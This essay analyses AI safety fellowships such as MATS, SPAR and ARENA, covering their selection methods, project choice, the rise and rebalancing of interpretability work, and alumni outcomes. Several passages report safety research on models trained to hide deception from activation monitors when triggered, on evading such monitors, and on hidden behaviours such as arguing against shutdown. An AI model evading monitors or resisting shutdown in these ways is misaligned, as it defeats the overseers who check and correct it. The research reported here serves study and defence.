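Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect target. A mentor who rated a fellow's research highly tended to rate the fellow highly on everything else, including knowledge of AI safety. The fellows chosen in summer 2026 had only just started, so the analysis couldn't test the new formula against their ratings, but MATS could do so now.

Other professions have the same trouble. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues studied five emergency medicine training programmes and found that the factors used to select new doctors did not correlate with how those doctors performed in their first year.

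MATS can probably identify applicants who are very unlikely to succeed, but it has much less basis for predicting that the person ranked 100th will do better work than the person ranked 200th. Tracking the applicants it rejected would help show how good its choices are.

A fellowship has more freedom in choosing applicants than it may appear to have when its scores look precise. If it favours applicants near the cut-off who have more familiar backgrounds or more conventional views of the risks, it affects what the field studies, without good evidence that this improves the research. It could give some of those places to people from distant fields, or to people who give good reasons for an unusual view, and probably lose little.

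### Watching people work

An alternative is to watch applicants do some research before choosing among them, as Neel Nanda's interpretability stream does. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online trial for about 32 people, about eight of whom would then join the full programme.

Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's regular admissions, and the formula rejected 14 of them. Eight of those 14 still ended up on a stream's list, about the same rate as the five out of nine whom the formula passed. This suggests that watching someone work can lead to a different choice from reading their application, though most of these listings came through Nanda's own process, so they don't show that other mentors would have agreed.

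But about 24 people spend five weeks on a trial without getting a place in the full programme, and anyone with a demanding job or young children may be unable to take part. Few mentors could supervise 32 people at once.

SPAR, by contrast, lets each mentor set the criteria. A mentor can accept a chemist whom a central formula might reject, but if another mentor turned down every chemist who applied, SPAR would have no common score to reveal the pattern. It could get some of the benefit of MATS's analysis by recording each applicant's background and checking after each round whom its mentors had accepted.

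## Setting and reviewing the research project

Admission to a fellowship determines a fellow's general area, but programs differ in who chooses the research question and when. SPAR mentors usually choose the question before anyone applies. At MATS, mentors and fellows often settle it in the first two weeks, and some mentors give fellows much more say than others.

### The mentor posts a proposal

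SPAR posts its mentors' proposals online, and applicants pick the ones they want to work on. In 2024 it expected to host every proposal it received, according to SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*, and wrote privately to mentors whose projects fell outside its guidelines. It has since become more selective.

Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind led a SPAR project in autumn 2025. Jain had already found that people and AI models could check facts better together than either could alone, and the project tested whether this held for other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put 1,886 questions to an AI model and more than 420 people. In the main comparison, the model got 68.9% right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. Using the people's answers where the model seemed unsure raised the score only to 69.3%. There was little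 to gain, because the people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. The model was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

The paper has 16 authors, but its question grew out of earlier research by Jain, the project's mentor. SPAR put more people to work on a question Jain already had. In spring 2026, Jain posted another project, on how people and AI can work together to identify harmful conversations.

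Applicants choose among questions, but competition limits their choice. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR puts a badge on projects with few applications and advises people to apply widely. This is good advice for someone who mainly wants research experience, but some mentees probably spend three months on their sixth or seventh choice of question.

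### Mentors pitch several projects

In the Megastream, which MATS mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations shared in summer 2026, projects were chosen after the fellows arrived. Dozens of researchers pitched projects. As in the Anthropic stream that autumn, the fellows had a trial week and could pitch projects themselves.

During the trial week, a fellow can find out that an idea doesn't work before committing to it, which isn't possible with a posted proposal. The trial also suits ideas that show some promise within a week. The mentors in MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* ask for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly".

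Fellows can pitch their own projects, but each project needs a primary mentor, who has the main say at key milestones, so a fellow's idea presumably goes ahead only if a mentor adopts it.

MATS's project lists name each project's mentor but not the person who suggested it, so outsiders can't use them to trace an idea from pitch to result. A project from summer 2025 still shows the kind of work these mentors supervise. Evan Hubinger, whom MATS mentions among the people who pitch projects, supervised Julius Steen's study of how worried people should be that models can recognise when they are being tested. By August, according to MATS (2025), Steen had found that this awareness often depended on the task and was difficult to trigger naturally.

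### The fellow proposes

In a listing titled "You choose" in SPAR's spring 2026 round, Aaron Scher of MIRI offered to supervise any project the mentee wanted, provided it was highly relevant to the work of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In another listing, mentees could pick a documented quirk of human behaviour and test whether language models share it.

MATS mentors in autumn 2026 varied just as much. One biosecurity mentor gave fellows "wide latitude" to choose a project, with the mentor's agreement, while two other biosecurity streams offered a short list. A cybersecurity stream assigned the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. In MATS's survey of its winter 2023–24 round, mentors most commonly shaped the project without dictating it.

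Fellows who help choose their project still tend to stay close to their mentor's interests. In summer 2025, three MATS fellows worked with Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Alex Kastner wrote a new branch of the scenario, in which the head of the leading AI company gives its systems secret loyalties and later uses them to seize power. Steven Veld wrote a branch that changed two assumptions, about how competitive the American AI race is and how well a misaligned AI can resist shutdown. Brendan Halstead built a model to forecast how long countries could rely on a treaty to pause AI development.

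MATS doesn't record which of these ideas came from the fellows. A similar stream in autumn 2026 chose projects by discussing ideas with each fellow. The three results from Lifland's stream also differ enough to suggest that his fellows had a real say. Yet all three are about how AI might develop over the next few years, which is Lifland's own subject.

For most newcomers, working on a mentor's proposal is probably the safest way to get a useful result in three months. But if no mentor has thought of a question, only a fellow can bring it into a fellowship. SPAR could make more room for such questions by asking about ten experienced mentors to add a "You choose" option to their listings.

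### What SPAR's projects cover

SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Its announcement of the round grouped them by topic and gave approximate figures for the three largest groups.

| Topic | Projects | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | about 58 | 42% |
| Policy and governance | about 45 | 33% |
| Security | about 21 | 15% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 | 13% |
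| Biosecurity | 11 | 8% |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 | 5% |
| AI welfare | 6 | 4% |

The numbers add up to 166 because many projects have more than one label. For example, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley proposed to look inside models for early signs of deception and power-seeking, and their project is labeled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

Policy projects in SPAR rose from just over 30 in the previous round to about 45, growing at roughly the same rate as the programme as a whole. Biosecurity projects rose from none to 11 because SPAR began to accept them, so the programme's own rules clearly changed the mix in that case. For the other topics, the numbers mostly reflect which mentors applied. All of these figures count projects rather than people.

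### Checks during a MATS fellowship

In winter 2023–24, ten former fellows marked MATS fellows' mid-programme research plans out of 100. The threat model (an account of how AI could cause the harm in question) was worth 20 marks, the theory of change 40 and the planned work 40, so a competent plan to answer an unimportant question could lose more than half the marks. The median score was 76.

The plan comes too late to affect the choice of question much, though. In a ten-week fellowship, a fellow who gets a poor mark for their theory of change has about five weeks left and would have to start again. MATS could ask for half a page on the threat model and theory of change in the second week, before the fellow commits to a project.

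Research managers on the MATS staff meet most fellows and mentors every week. When MATS first tried this in 2023, the manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing it needed and whether the fellow had feedback for the mentor. None of these questions was about whether the project was worth doing, although one fellow in the next round said their manager had encouraged them to think about the project's theory of change. The median fellow in that round estimated that the meetings had helped them get 10% more done. But 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. A manager who lacks that experience can help a fellow finish a project, but will find it hard to tell a senior researcher that it is the wrong project.

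Fellows present their work at the end of the fellowship. In winter 2023–24, each gave a ten-minute talk, which the audience scored out of 100, with up to 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. The average score was 86. In more recent rounds, everyone has presented a poster and a few teams have given talks. The audience may notice a weak reason for doing the research, but only after the fellow has completed it.

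MATS then decides whether to fund an extension. For the extension that began in April 2024, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the quality of the research plan and whether the fellow had secured outside money, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Outside funding was not guaranteed, since the Long-Term Future Fund turned down 12 of the 42 fellows who applied to it.

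Fellows no longer have to find their own funding. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they need a strong project and an endorsement from their mentor, and MATS arranges the money. This spares them weeks of writing grant applications, but it also removes the judgement of a funder who had no part in choosing the project, whereas the mentor who endorses it may well have proposed it.

### Whether short deadlines favour quick experiments

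A fellow who has ten or twelve weeks and needs a publication to get a job has good reason to choose a question that a few experiments can answer. A proof might take a year or never be found, and a study that follows people's use of AI over several years can't be finished in that time. If enough fellows reason this way, fellowships will push the field towards quick experiments even if nobody thinks these matter most.

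Fellows feel pressure to publish. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, more than 60% said their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety research, making it the most common obstacle. The share had fallen during the programme, whereas in the previous round it had risen. MATS attributed this to fellows focusing more deliberately on publishable projects, instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish. This is what one would expect from the argument about deadlines, although MATS based its explanation partly on anecdotes and saw the change as an improvement.

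Theory is also scarce in the project lists. Of the 71 posters that MATS listed for summer 2025, nine were in the agency track, where most theoretical work belongs. Judging by their abstracts, five of the nine were mainly theoretical and the other four were studies of language models. But MATS also has few theory mentors, and a mentor who does experiments would probably offer experiments even if fellowships lasted two years. We therefore can't tell from the lists how much of the scarcity is due to the deadline and how much is due to the choice of mentors.

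SPAR's list is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, because most of its policy projects involve no experiments. In one, Alex Mark's mentees study how Japan's samurai lost their position after 1868 and what this suggests about AI gradually displacing people. A three-month limit seems to favour narrow questions more than it favours any particular method.

Theorists narrow their questions too. One of Joar Skalse's projects at SPAR takes on a manageable piece of a theory of agency. It aims to find a mathematical definition of how "agentic" a reward function is (a reward function specifies what an AI system should aim for) and study its properties. In the MATS stream run by Richard Ngo, Sandy Tanwisuth spent summer 2025 studying how an AI system could determine when to abstain from a decision, and the results included a set of open problems.

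Long studies are harder to fit into three months. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI experts, offered SPAR mentees the data from four rounds of her survey. They could look for new patterns in that time, but they could not have collected the data themselves. Some mentors divide a long project between successive teams. Georg Lange's previous SPAR team built AI agents that explain individual features inside a language model, and the spring 2026 project extends the method to whole circuits. The work can continue for years this way, but each mentee sees only one part of it and the mentor decides what comes next.

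Money also limits what fellows attempt. A fellow from the winter 2026 round writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for computing, or about $12,000 over the programme. A few fellows running reinforcement learning experiments, which train a model by trial and error, spent more than $40,000 in three months. The same fellow reports that MATS would double the budget for the next round "to encourage more ambitious projects". Cost may therefore have kept some experiments small.

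### What extensions and theory streams change

One reply to the argument about deadlines is that most fellows go on to an extension. MATS put the share at about 75% when it advertised its summer 2026 round, and at over 80% for the autumn round. Extension fellows in the autumn round would receive $7,680 a month and money for computing.

The four-month extension in 2024 shows how much extra time can matter. Nearly all the fellows who took part said that they had only started to build momentum in the ten-week programme and were far from having publishable results. About 75% went on to release a paper, blog post or code. MATS gives two different figures for how many had work accepted by a conference: 57% of those who released something, or about 43% of everyone, and 57% of everyone. The follow-up covered only 18 of the 36 fellows, so neither figure is very precise.

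A more recent project seems to have taken about as long. In March 2026, Jo Jiao and Boyd Kane gave a talk at MATS's closing symposium on how retraining a small part of a language model can expose hidden misbehaviour. A paper with a very similar title, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), came out in November. One of the behaviours it covers is arguing against shutting down an AI system with objections that sound practical, such as the risks of a transition. If the talk and the paper come from the same project, the paper took about eight more months.

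However, fellows on an extension still face deadlines. The 2024 extension began on April 1, and submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were due on May 22. A fellow who wanted to submit there could use only about seven weeks of the four-month extension before the deadline. MATS observed that conference deadlines shaped what fellows focused on, and it considered adding milestones to match them.

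Fellows also have to choose a project before they know whether they will get an extension. When they apply for one, they can probably make a better case with a partly successful experiment than with an unfinished proof. The risk of rejection is modest if MATS accepts 80% of extension applicants, but the rate could be lower for theorists. MATS could check by comparing acceptance rates across tracks.

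The theory streams better address the worry about theory, because their mentors know how slow the work can be. Most MATS fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on several projects, so one failed idea needn't ruin the fellowship. Theorists can also get results in twelve weeks. In winter 2026, researchers in MATS's agency track derived lower bounds on what a system must know about the world to guarantee safety. But these streams have few places, and they don't help fellows elsewhere who want to run a two-year experiment.

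MATS could promise a few fellows a full year of funding when it admits them, on the condition that they choose a question that needs that long. If it picked these fellows at random from those who wanted a longer project, it could compare the questions they chose with those the others chose and learn how much the deadline affects the choice.

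## Checking the balance between methods: the case of interpretability

Theory has few places in fellowships, but in early 2024 MATS decided that too many of its fellows were working on interpretability. Interpretability is a good subject for checking whether programmes lead the field or follow it, because MATS has published figures on it for several rounds, and Google DeepMind, where some of the best-known mentors work, later changed its own approach to the subject. A programme that leads the field would change its mix of research before a large employer did.

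### Why interpretability is easy to start

ARENA was already teaching mechanistic interpretability and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in its second round in 2023. The two topics still fill one of the four weeks that follow the optional refresher. In the September 2025 round, participants studied induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They also worked with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can understand. They could read and edit that activity with TransformerLens, a free software library, without building their own tools first.

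In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant and teaching assistant describes the exercises as small and self-contained, with right answers and ready-made tests. The interpretability week has five or six large sets of them for its last three days alone. The former assistant objects that the exercises leave out deciding what to try, which real research requires. But small exercises with checkable answers also make interpretability attractive to beginners, who can reproduce a published result within days and know that they got it right. Newcomers to theory rarely get encouragement that quickly.

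ARENA's teaching also saves people more time in interpretability than in evaluations. Participants in the May and June 2026 round estimated that learning the interpretability week's material on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks, compared with 1.3 for the evaluations week. Their estimate for reinforcement learning was higher, at 3.3 weeks, but that skill is useful in many kinds of safety research.

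Organisers seem to keep interpretability when they shorten ARENA. The proposal's author recalls that in the second round of ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, three of the ten days went to interpretability exercises, two to reinforcement learning and none to evaluations.

ARENA asks participants at the end which part of the course they liked best.

| ARENA round | Participants | Chose interpretability | Chose reinforcement learning | Chose evaluations |
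|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 29 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| May–June 2026 | 26 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Over the three rounds, 32 of 82 people chose interpretability as their favourite week and six chose evaluations. But people may not plan to work on the topic they enjoyed most, and some of the gap comes from the quality of the material. Participants in the latest round found the evaluations exercises less polished than the earlier ones. By the end, they still felt more competent in evaluations (7.3 out of 10, on average) than in interpretability (just over 6).

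In September 2025, some ARENA participants wanted two weeks of interpretability instead of one. By the following summer, a participant was asking whether ARENA should cut back on interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing.

A few mentors have also brought in many newcomers. Neel Nanda's online trial leads to about eight full places, but it also helps people who don't get one. According to Nanda's *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, five people who did only the trial in the summer 2025 round found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers, though the two groups may overlap. Arthur Conmy, a Google DeepMind researcher who also mentors at MATS, plans to interview people from the trial whom Nanda doesn't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

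The career of Can Rager shows how these parts can fit together. Rager, a physics graduate, moved into interpretability through ARENA and AI Safety Camp, another research programme. According to MATS's *Can Rager*, Rager and several collaborators, including Nanda, started SAE Bench, a set of tests for interpretability methods, during the summer 2024 round. Tools like this make it easier for newcomers to start.

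### The 52% round and what MATS did about it

At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 round, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. The closing symposium lasted two days, and interpretability took up all of the first day.

MATS responded by planning to move its research away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and towards evaluations, scalable oversight and control. It based the decision on the share of talks featuring mechanistic interpretability (37%), which it considered too high, rather than on the broader 52% figure.

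When choosing mentors for that round, MATS had already considered that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field, since it had about 60 fellows and the field had about 500 technical researchers.

The table gives interpretability's share of MATS before and after the decision. MATS didn't count the same thing each time.

| Round | What the figure counts | Share |
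|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects, mechanistic only | about 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations | 52% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations, mechanistic only | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Mentors | 18% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | Streams in the empirical track | 24% |

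Interpretability's share of the winter 2023–24 round could be 37%, 44% or 52%, depending on how it is measured. Comparing the 52% with the 18% of mentors a year later would suggest that interpretability had fallen by almost two-thirds. It is fairer to compare fellows with fellows, and the share of fellows in interpretability fell from 44% to 23%, or by about half, which is still a large change for one year.

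The winter 2023–24 figure also looks like a peak. The previous summer, about a fifth of final projects at MATS involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. MATS took on 16 new mentors between the two rounds, which alone could have changed the mix of projects a great deal.

Counts of mentors can mislead too, since one mentor had ten fellows in the winter 2023–24 round, or about one in six.

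In the newest count, from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, 8 of the 34 empirical streams in summer 2026 (24%) were in interpretability. The count leaves out Nanda's stream and three streams that dropped out. It also leaves out tracks such as policy, so interpretability's share of the whole programme was probably lower.

It's hard to tell whether interpretability has been growing again since winter 2024–25. The 31% of posters in winter 2026 is higher than the 23% of fellows a year earlier, but posters are only a rough guide. The trend may become harder for outsiders to follow, because MATS no longer has an interpretability track. MATS's *Winter 2026* lists seven current tracks, and interpretability now falls mostly under the empirical one. At SPAR, mechanistic interpretability made up 13% of projects in spring 2026.

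MATS went against its applicants' wishes when it cut back on interpretability. As it prepared for summer 2024, interpretability was still the most popular subject among both prospective fellows and mentors. The following winter, the subject accounted for 28% of the researchers who applied to mentor but, as the table shows, only 18% of those who became mentors.

Interpretability may still be oversubscribed at MATS. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams. Only slightly more, 627, applied to at least one of the 13 streams in control and oversight.

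The effect on the field was probably modest in any one round. If the winter 2023–24 cohort had devoted 23% of its places to interpretability instead of 44%, about 13 fellows would have worked on something else. That is 2–3% of the 500 researchers in MATS's estimate, though the effect would build up over repeated rounds.

### Whether too many people chose it

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the best-known case against interpretability's popularity in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie went through the ways interpretability might reduce risk, starting from a list by Nanda, and argued that most were weak or that other methods would work better. One hope is that researchers will catch a deceptive model by examining its internals, which Segerie thought was out of reach. Segerie also thought that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over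 other technical work.

The main counterargument is that a deceptive model may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, so researchers would need a way to check it that doesn't depend on its behaviour.

Fellows from MATS's winter 2025 round have since produced evidence that bears on this hope. In one project, Max McGuinness and colleagues trained language models to hide harmless concepts, such as which language they were using, from monitors that read their internal activity. The models hid a concept when a trigger phrase indicated that someone was looking for it. They could then also hide deception, which they had not been trained to hide, and evade monitors that had not been used in their training. In another project, Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner trained models to evade such monitors and found that some types were easy to fool, while others that used the whole response still worked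 well.

So Segerie was right that looking inside a model does not guarantee catching deception. But the researchers had to train the models to hide, and some of the monitors still worked, which is a reason to keep developing them.

None of this settles how many people should work on interpretability, because even a useful method can have too many researchers, and a doubtful one can have too few. The answer depends on whether the next fellow would do more good there than in control, governance or theory, but Segerie's arguments are mostly about the method as a whole.

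An ARENA participant answered the criticism by saying that interpretability had drawn them away from finance, not from other safety work. If most people who took up interpretability were like this, its popularity would make the field larger without drawing people away from other areas. It could also help those areas if some of the newcomers later moved into them.

The reply probably holds for some of ARENA's participants, but for fewer of them recently. Only one of the 27 participants in September 2025 was already an alignment researcher. In May 2026, eight of the 26 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. A week that made interpretability more appealing to those eight could well have drawn them away from other safety work.

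The reply also works less well for a full-time fellowship. MATS has a fixed number of places, so a former trader who takes one to work on interpretability still displaces someone who might have studied control. Mentors' time is limited too. Almost all the mentors in winter 2023–24 said that an extra fellow would have taken time away from their own projects.

### Who made it popular

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, blames company leaders and grantmakers for much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability. If he is right, programmes mostly passed on a preference that began with those leaders and grantmakers.

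Grantmakers certainly had the means to influence the balance between methods. MATS has said that the number of fellows it could support depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Coefficient Giving funds ARENA and also donated to MATS in 2024. But MATS decided that year to cut interpretability's share, so if its largest funders wanted more interpretability, they didn't want it enough to prevent the cut.

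Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of how the term spread among language model researchers, describes a less centralised process that involved students and academic advisers as well as funders. Their account fits the programmes' own figures better, since interpretability was popular with applicants, prospective mentors and people who had just spent a week on it. The groups also influence one another. A student who enjoys ARENA's exercises looks for an interpretability mentor, a mentor with many good applicants asks for more places, and a funder sees an active area with plenty of capable people.

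These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different outcomes. If funders are the main cause of interpretability's popularity, it should shrink soon after they lose interest. If students are the main cause, interpretability should stay popular for as long as they enjoy the exercises.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. In the team's experiments, the autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar settings. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a small classifier trained to spot one property in a model's internal activity.

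The team described a broader change that December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Over the previous year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full. It now preferred to start from a specific safety problem, choose whichever method suited that problem and measure progress on a test task. Nanda, Conmy and ARENA founder Callum McDougall were among the authors.

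The rest of the field has not simply followed. A workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the NeurIPS conference drew more than 600 people in 2025. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the next one around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). Shallow Review's survey of safety research, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, lists 44 papers under sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, and three under pragmatic interpretability. Some pragmatic work probably appears under other headings, but researchers clearly hadn't abandoned the older approach.

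MATS announced its rebalancing in spring 2024, almost a year before DeepMind's team cut back on sparse autoencoders and about a year and a half before the December statement. MATS reduced the number of people working on interpretability, while DeepMind's team stayed in the subject and changed its methods, so MATS did not anticipate what DeepMind would do. MATS may also have been responding to critics such as Segerie, who had complained the year before about the number of junior researchers.

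ARENA made its main changes later. In its January 2026 round, the interpretability week still covered sparse autoencoders, and all three guest speakers came from DeepMind's interpretability team. Soon afterwards, ARENA completed its largest ever expansion of the course, announcing a chapter on pragmatic interpretability, more material on linear probes and new exercises on AI control. It was already preparing some of this in autumn 2025, after the DeepMind team's March announcement but before the December statement. Sparse autoencoders were still on the syllabus in summer 2026, alongside the new material.

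ARENA wants to hire someone to make sure that its course teaches "the most in-demand skills" as the field develops. Following demand is sensible for a course that prepares people for jobs, but it also means ARENA is unlikely to be the first to notice that an area has too many people.

Some people are involved in both the programmes and the company, however, so "following" isn't quite the right word. McDougall wrote much of ARENA's new material and works on the DeepMind team. Nanda helped to write the December statement, mentors at MATS and was one of the advisers who rated its prospective mentors. When people like these change their minds, the programmes and the company can change together without either having persuaded the other.

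Fellows may also have influenced the change. Rager and colleagues started SAE Bench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, several months before DeepMind's team stopped focusing on that method. But Nanda also worked on the tests, so the team may have been using a fellowship to examine its own methods.

### A way to check the balance

A programme should first choose one measure and keep using it. The best is probably the share of fellows working on each method, because it reflects how the programme divides its places. Posters and streams are easier to count but can represent very different numbers of people.

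The count needs a rule for projects that belong to two areas. Research on monitors that read a model's internal activity could count as interpretability or as control, and MATS put one summer 2026 stream in both groups. A fellow in such a stream could count as half in each. It would also help to separate attempts to reverse-engineer models from projects that merely use an interpretability tool, because otherwise the figures would not show DeepMind's change of direction.

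The programme should then publish the same share for applicants, prospective mentors and accepted mentors, to show where a change came from. If interpretability made up 30% of prospective mentors and 45% of fellows, the programme's own decisions would be responsible for the difference. If it made up 45% of both, the programme would only be passing on the balance it received.

ARENA has no streams to count, but it already surveys participants at the start and end of each round. In May and June 2026, 18 of the 26 said that their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, but ARENA didn't report in which direction. Both surveys could also ask which research area participants most want to work in. The question would take a minute to answer and would show whether the interpretability week changes their plans or only what they enjoy.

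The baseline is harder to choose. The obvious one is the share of working safety researchers who do interpretability. But that share includes the programme's past fellows, so a programme that has trained too many interpretability researchers would push up the baseline and then look balanced against it. The programme could reduce this problem by leaving them out of the count. Paper counts are a poor substitute, because some areas produce papers much faster than others. A second baseline, the share of open research jobs in each area, would show whether employers want more of the people the programme trains, although employers can be wrong about what the field needs.

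Small differences from the baseline mean little. In a cohort of 80, one stream of five fellows makes up about six percentage points, so a single mentor dropping out can shift the shares noticeably. It would be reasonable to hold a review if the gap exceeded ten points in two consecutive rounds. MATS hasn't published a baseline for the field, but interpretability's 28% share of prospective mentors in winter 2024–25 gives a rough one. The 44% share a year earlier was 16 points above it, and the 35% that MATS planned for summer 2024 was seven points above. Only the first gap exceeds ten points, so these two rounds would not have triggered a review.

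Interpretability can have a large share of places without having too many, so the review should look at the last few places awarded. MATS could compare the lowest-rated interpretability mentor it accepted with the highest-rated mentor it turned down in another area. The same two or three people should read both applications. If the first mentor averaged 6 out of 10 and the second 6.8, interpretability would have too many places unless MATS could give a good reason for the choice. If the ratings were reversed, even a 40% share might be justified.

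## Following alumni into jobs, new organisations and mentoring

How a fellowship divides its places among research subjects matters more if fellows keep working on the same subject afterwards. A fellow who studies interpretability for twelve weeks may change the field a great deal if they go on to found an interpretability organisation and supervise fellows of their own, but has hardly any effect on it if they then join a bank. Programmes publish plenty of figures on how many alumni stay in AI safety, but few on which subjects they work on.

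### MATS's two alumni surveys

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. During or since the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum.

People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If none of the 85 or so alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. The respondents were in very different positions. One was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

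Only one respondent in MATS's compiled statistics reported working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Two more gave that answer later, and two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of training a model. When a reader asked about jobs at AI companies, MATS replied that people on the companies' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category. The survey therefore can't show how many alumni those companies employed.

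MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It published a breakdown of 106 of these by each respondent's most recent round. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of people and combines those who did only the main programme with those who went on to an extension. A frontier company is one that develops the most advanced models.

| Latest round | Respondents | Had published since | At a safety organisation | At a frontier company |
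|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 22 | 28 | 22 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 | 32 | 31 |
| Total | 106 | 68 | 101 | 86 |

According to these figures, 95% of respondents worked at a safety organisation and 81% at a frontier company, so at least 81 people must be in both columns. That is possible if a safety team at Anthropic counts as both, but MATS doesn't define either category. Its written summary gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", but every group in its table is at 83% or higher.

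The frontier column is especially hard to believe. It includes 31 of the 33 people from the summer 2025 round, which was just ending. At about the same time, MATS reported that 75 of that round's 98 fellows were continuing into the extension. Perhaps some respondents counted a mentor's employer as their own. Until MATS publishes the wording of the question, the 81% is not a reliable estimate of how many alumni work for AI companies.

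Survey respondents also said how MATS had helped them, most often mentioning improved research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). According to the written summary, connections and résumés dominated and people named skills less often, but that is true only if résumés, connections and references count as one category, with 75 mentions in total. In the 2024 survey, too, more people said MATS had helped them get through job applications by improving their skills (49%) than by giving them credentials (38%).

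Whether a fellowship gives people specialised skills or a better résumé matters for the research agenda. A fellow who has spent months learning to study a model's internals has a good reason to look for another interpretability project, while a better résumé helps with almost any job.

### Figures from other sources

In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of people who finished before that year worked in AI safety or security. In August 2026, when it had trained more than 527 researchers, it still gave 80%, but by November it put the share at 75% of those who finished before 2026. The figure may have fallen because the newest alumni were still looking for work, or because MATS did a new count. Placement rates can differ between a programme's own pages, as *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out, and none of them shows what alumni would have done without the programme.

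MATS also reports more than 215 publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each. Other researchers clearly use much of this work.

Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in one of its programmes. It had an AI agent search for past participants, then checked each match by hand, including whether the employer was working to reduce risks from AI. Kairos calls the count conservative. The manual check would remove false matches but wouldn't find anyone the agent had missed. Kairos doesn't give the total number of participants, so the share who took such jobs can't be calculated.

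Following alumni may soon become easier. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database where programmes and employers share information about consenting participants, and hopes it will also help track programmes' results. The database could also spread one programme's judgements to others. If a SPAR mentor's opinion of Hanna reaches every fellowship and employer she applies to, the mentor will influence her career more than her project.

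*Where do AI safety fellows go?* has the broadest data. Chris Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and found that about 80% seemed to be still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. A third of the profiles came from MATS, which is another reason to doubt that four-fifths of MATS alumni are at frontier companies. Clay worked quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement about which jobs counted, and describes the results as "directional".

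The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, because Clay could only find people who listed their fellowship. A commenter noted that Clay had found 218 people from MATS when MATS reported 446, and suspected that some of the missing alumni had left the field and no longer listed MATS. If so, the 80% figure is too high.

Clay's figures on repeat fellowships depend less on judgement. About a fifth of the people (139) had done more than one fellowship. In the MATS group, 33 had done another fellowship beforehand and 15 did one afterwards. At ERA, another research fellowship, 8 had done one before and 17 did one after. The strongest links were between MATS and SPAR, and between ERA and the Centre for the Governance of AI's fellowship, with 13 people moving directly between each pair. Seven moved between MATS and ARENA.

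Topics can pass from programme to programme through these moves, since mentors favour applicants with related experience. But 85% of the MATS profiles listed no earlier fellowship. The true share is lower, because people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, yet many fellows evidently arrive with interests they developed elsewhere.

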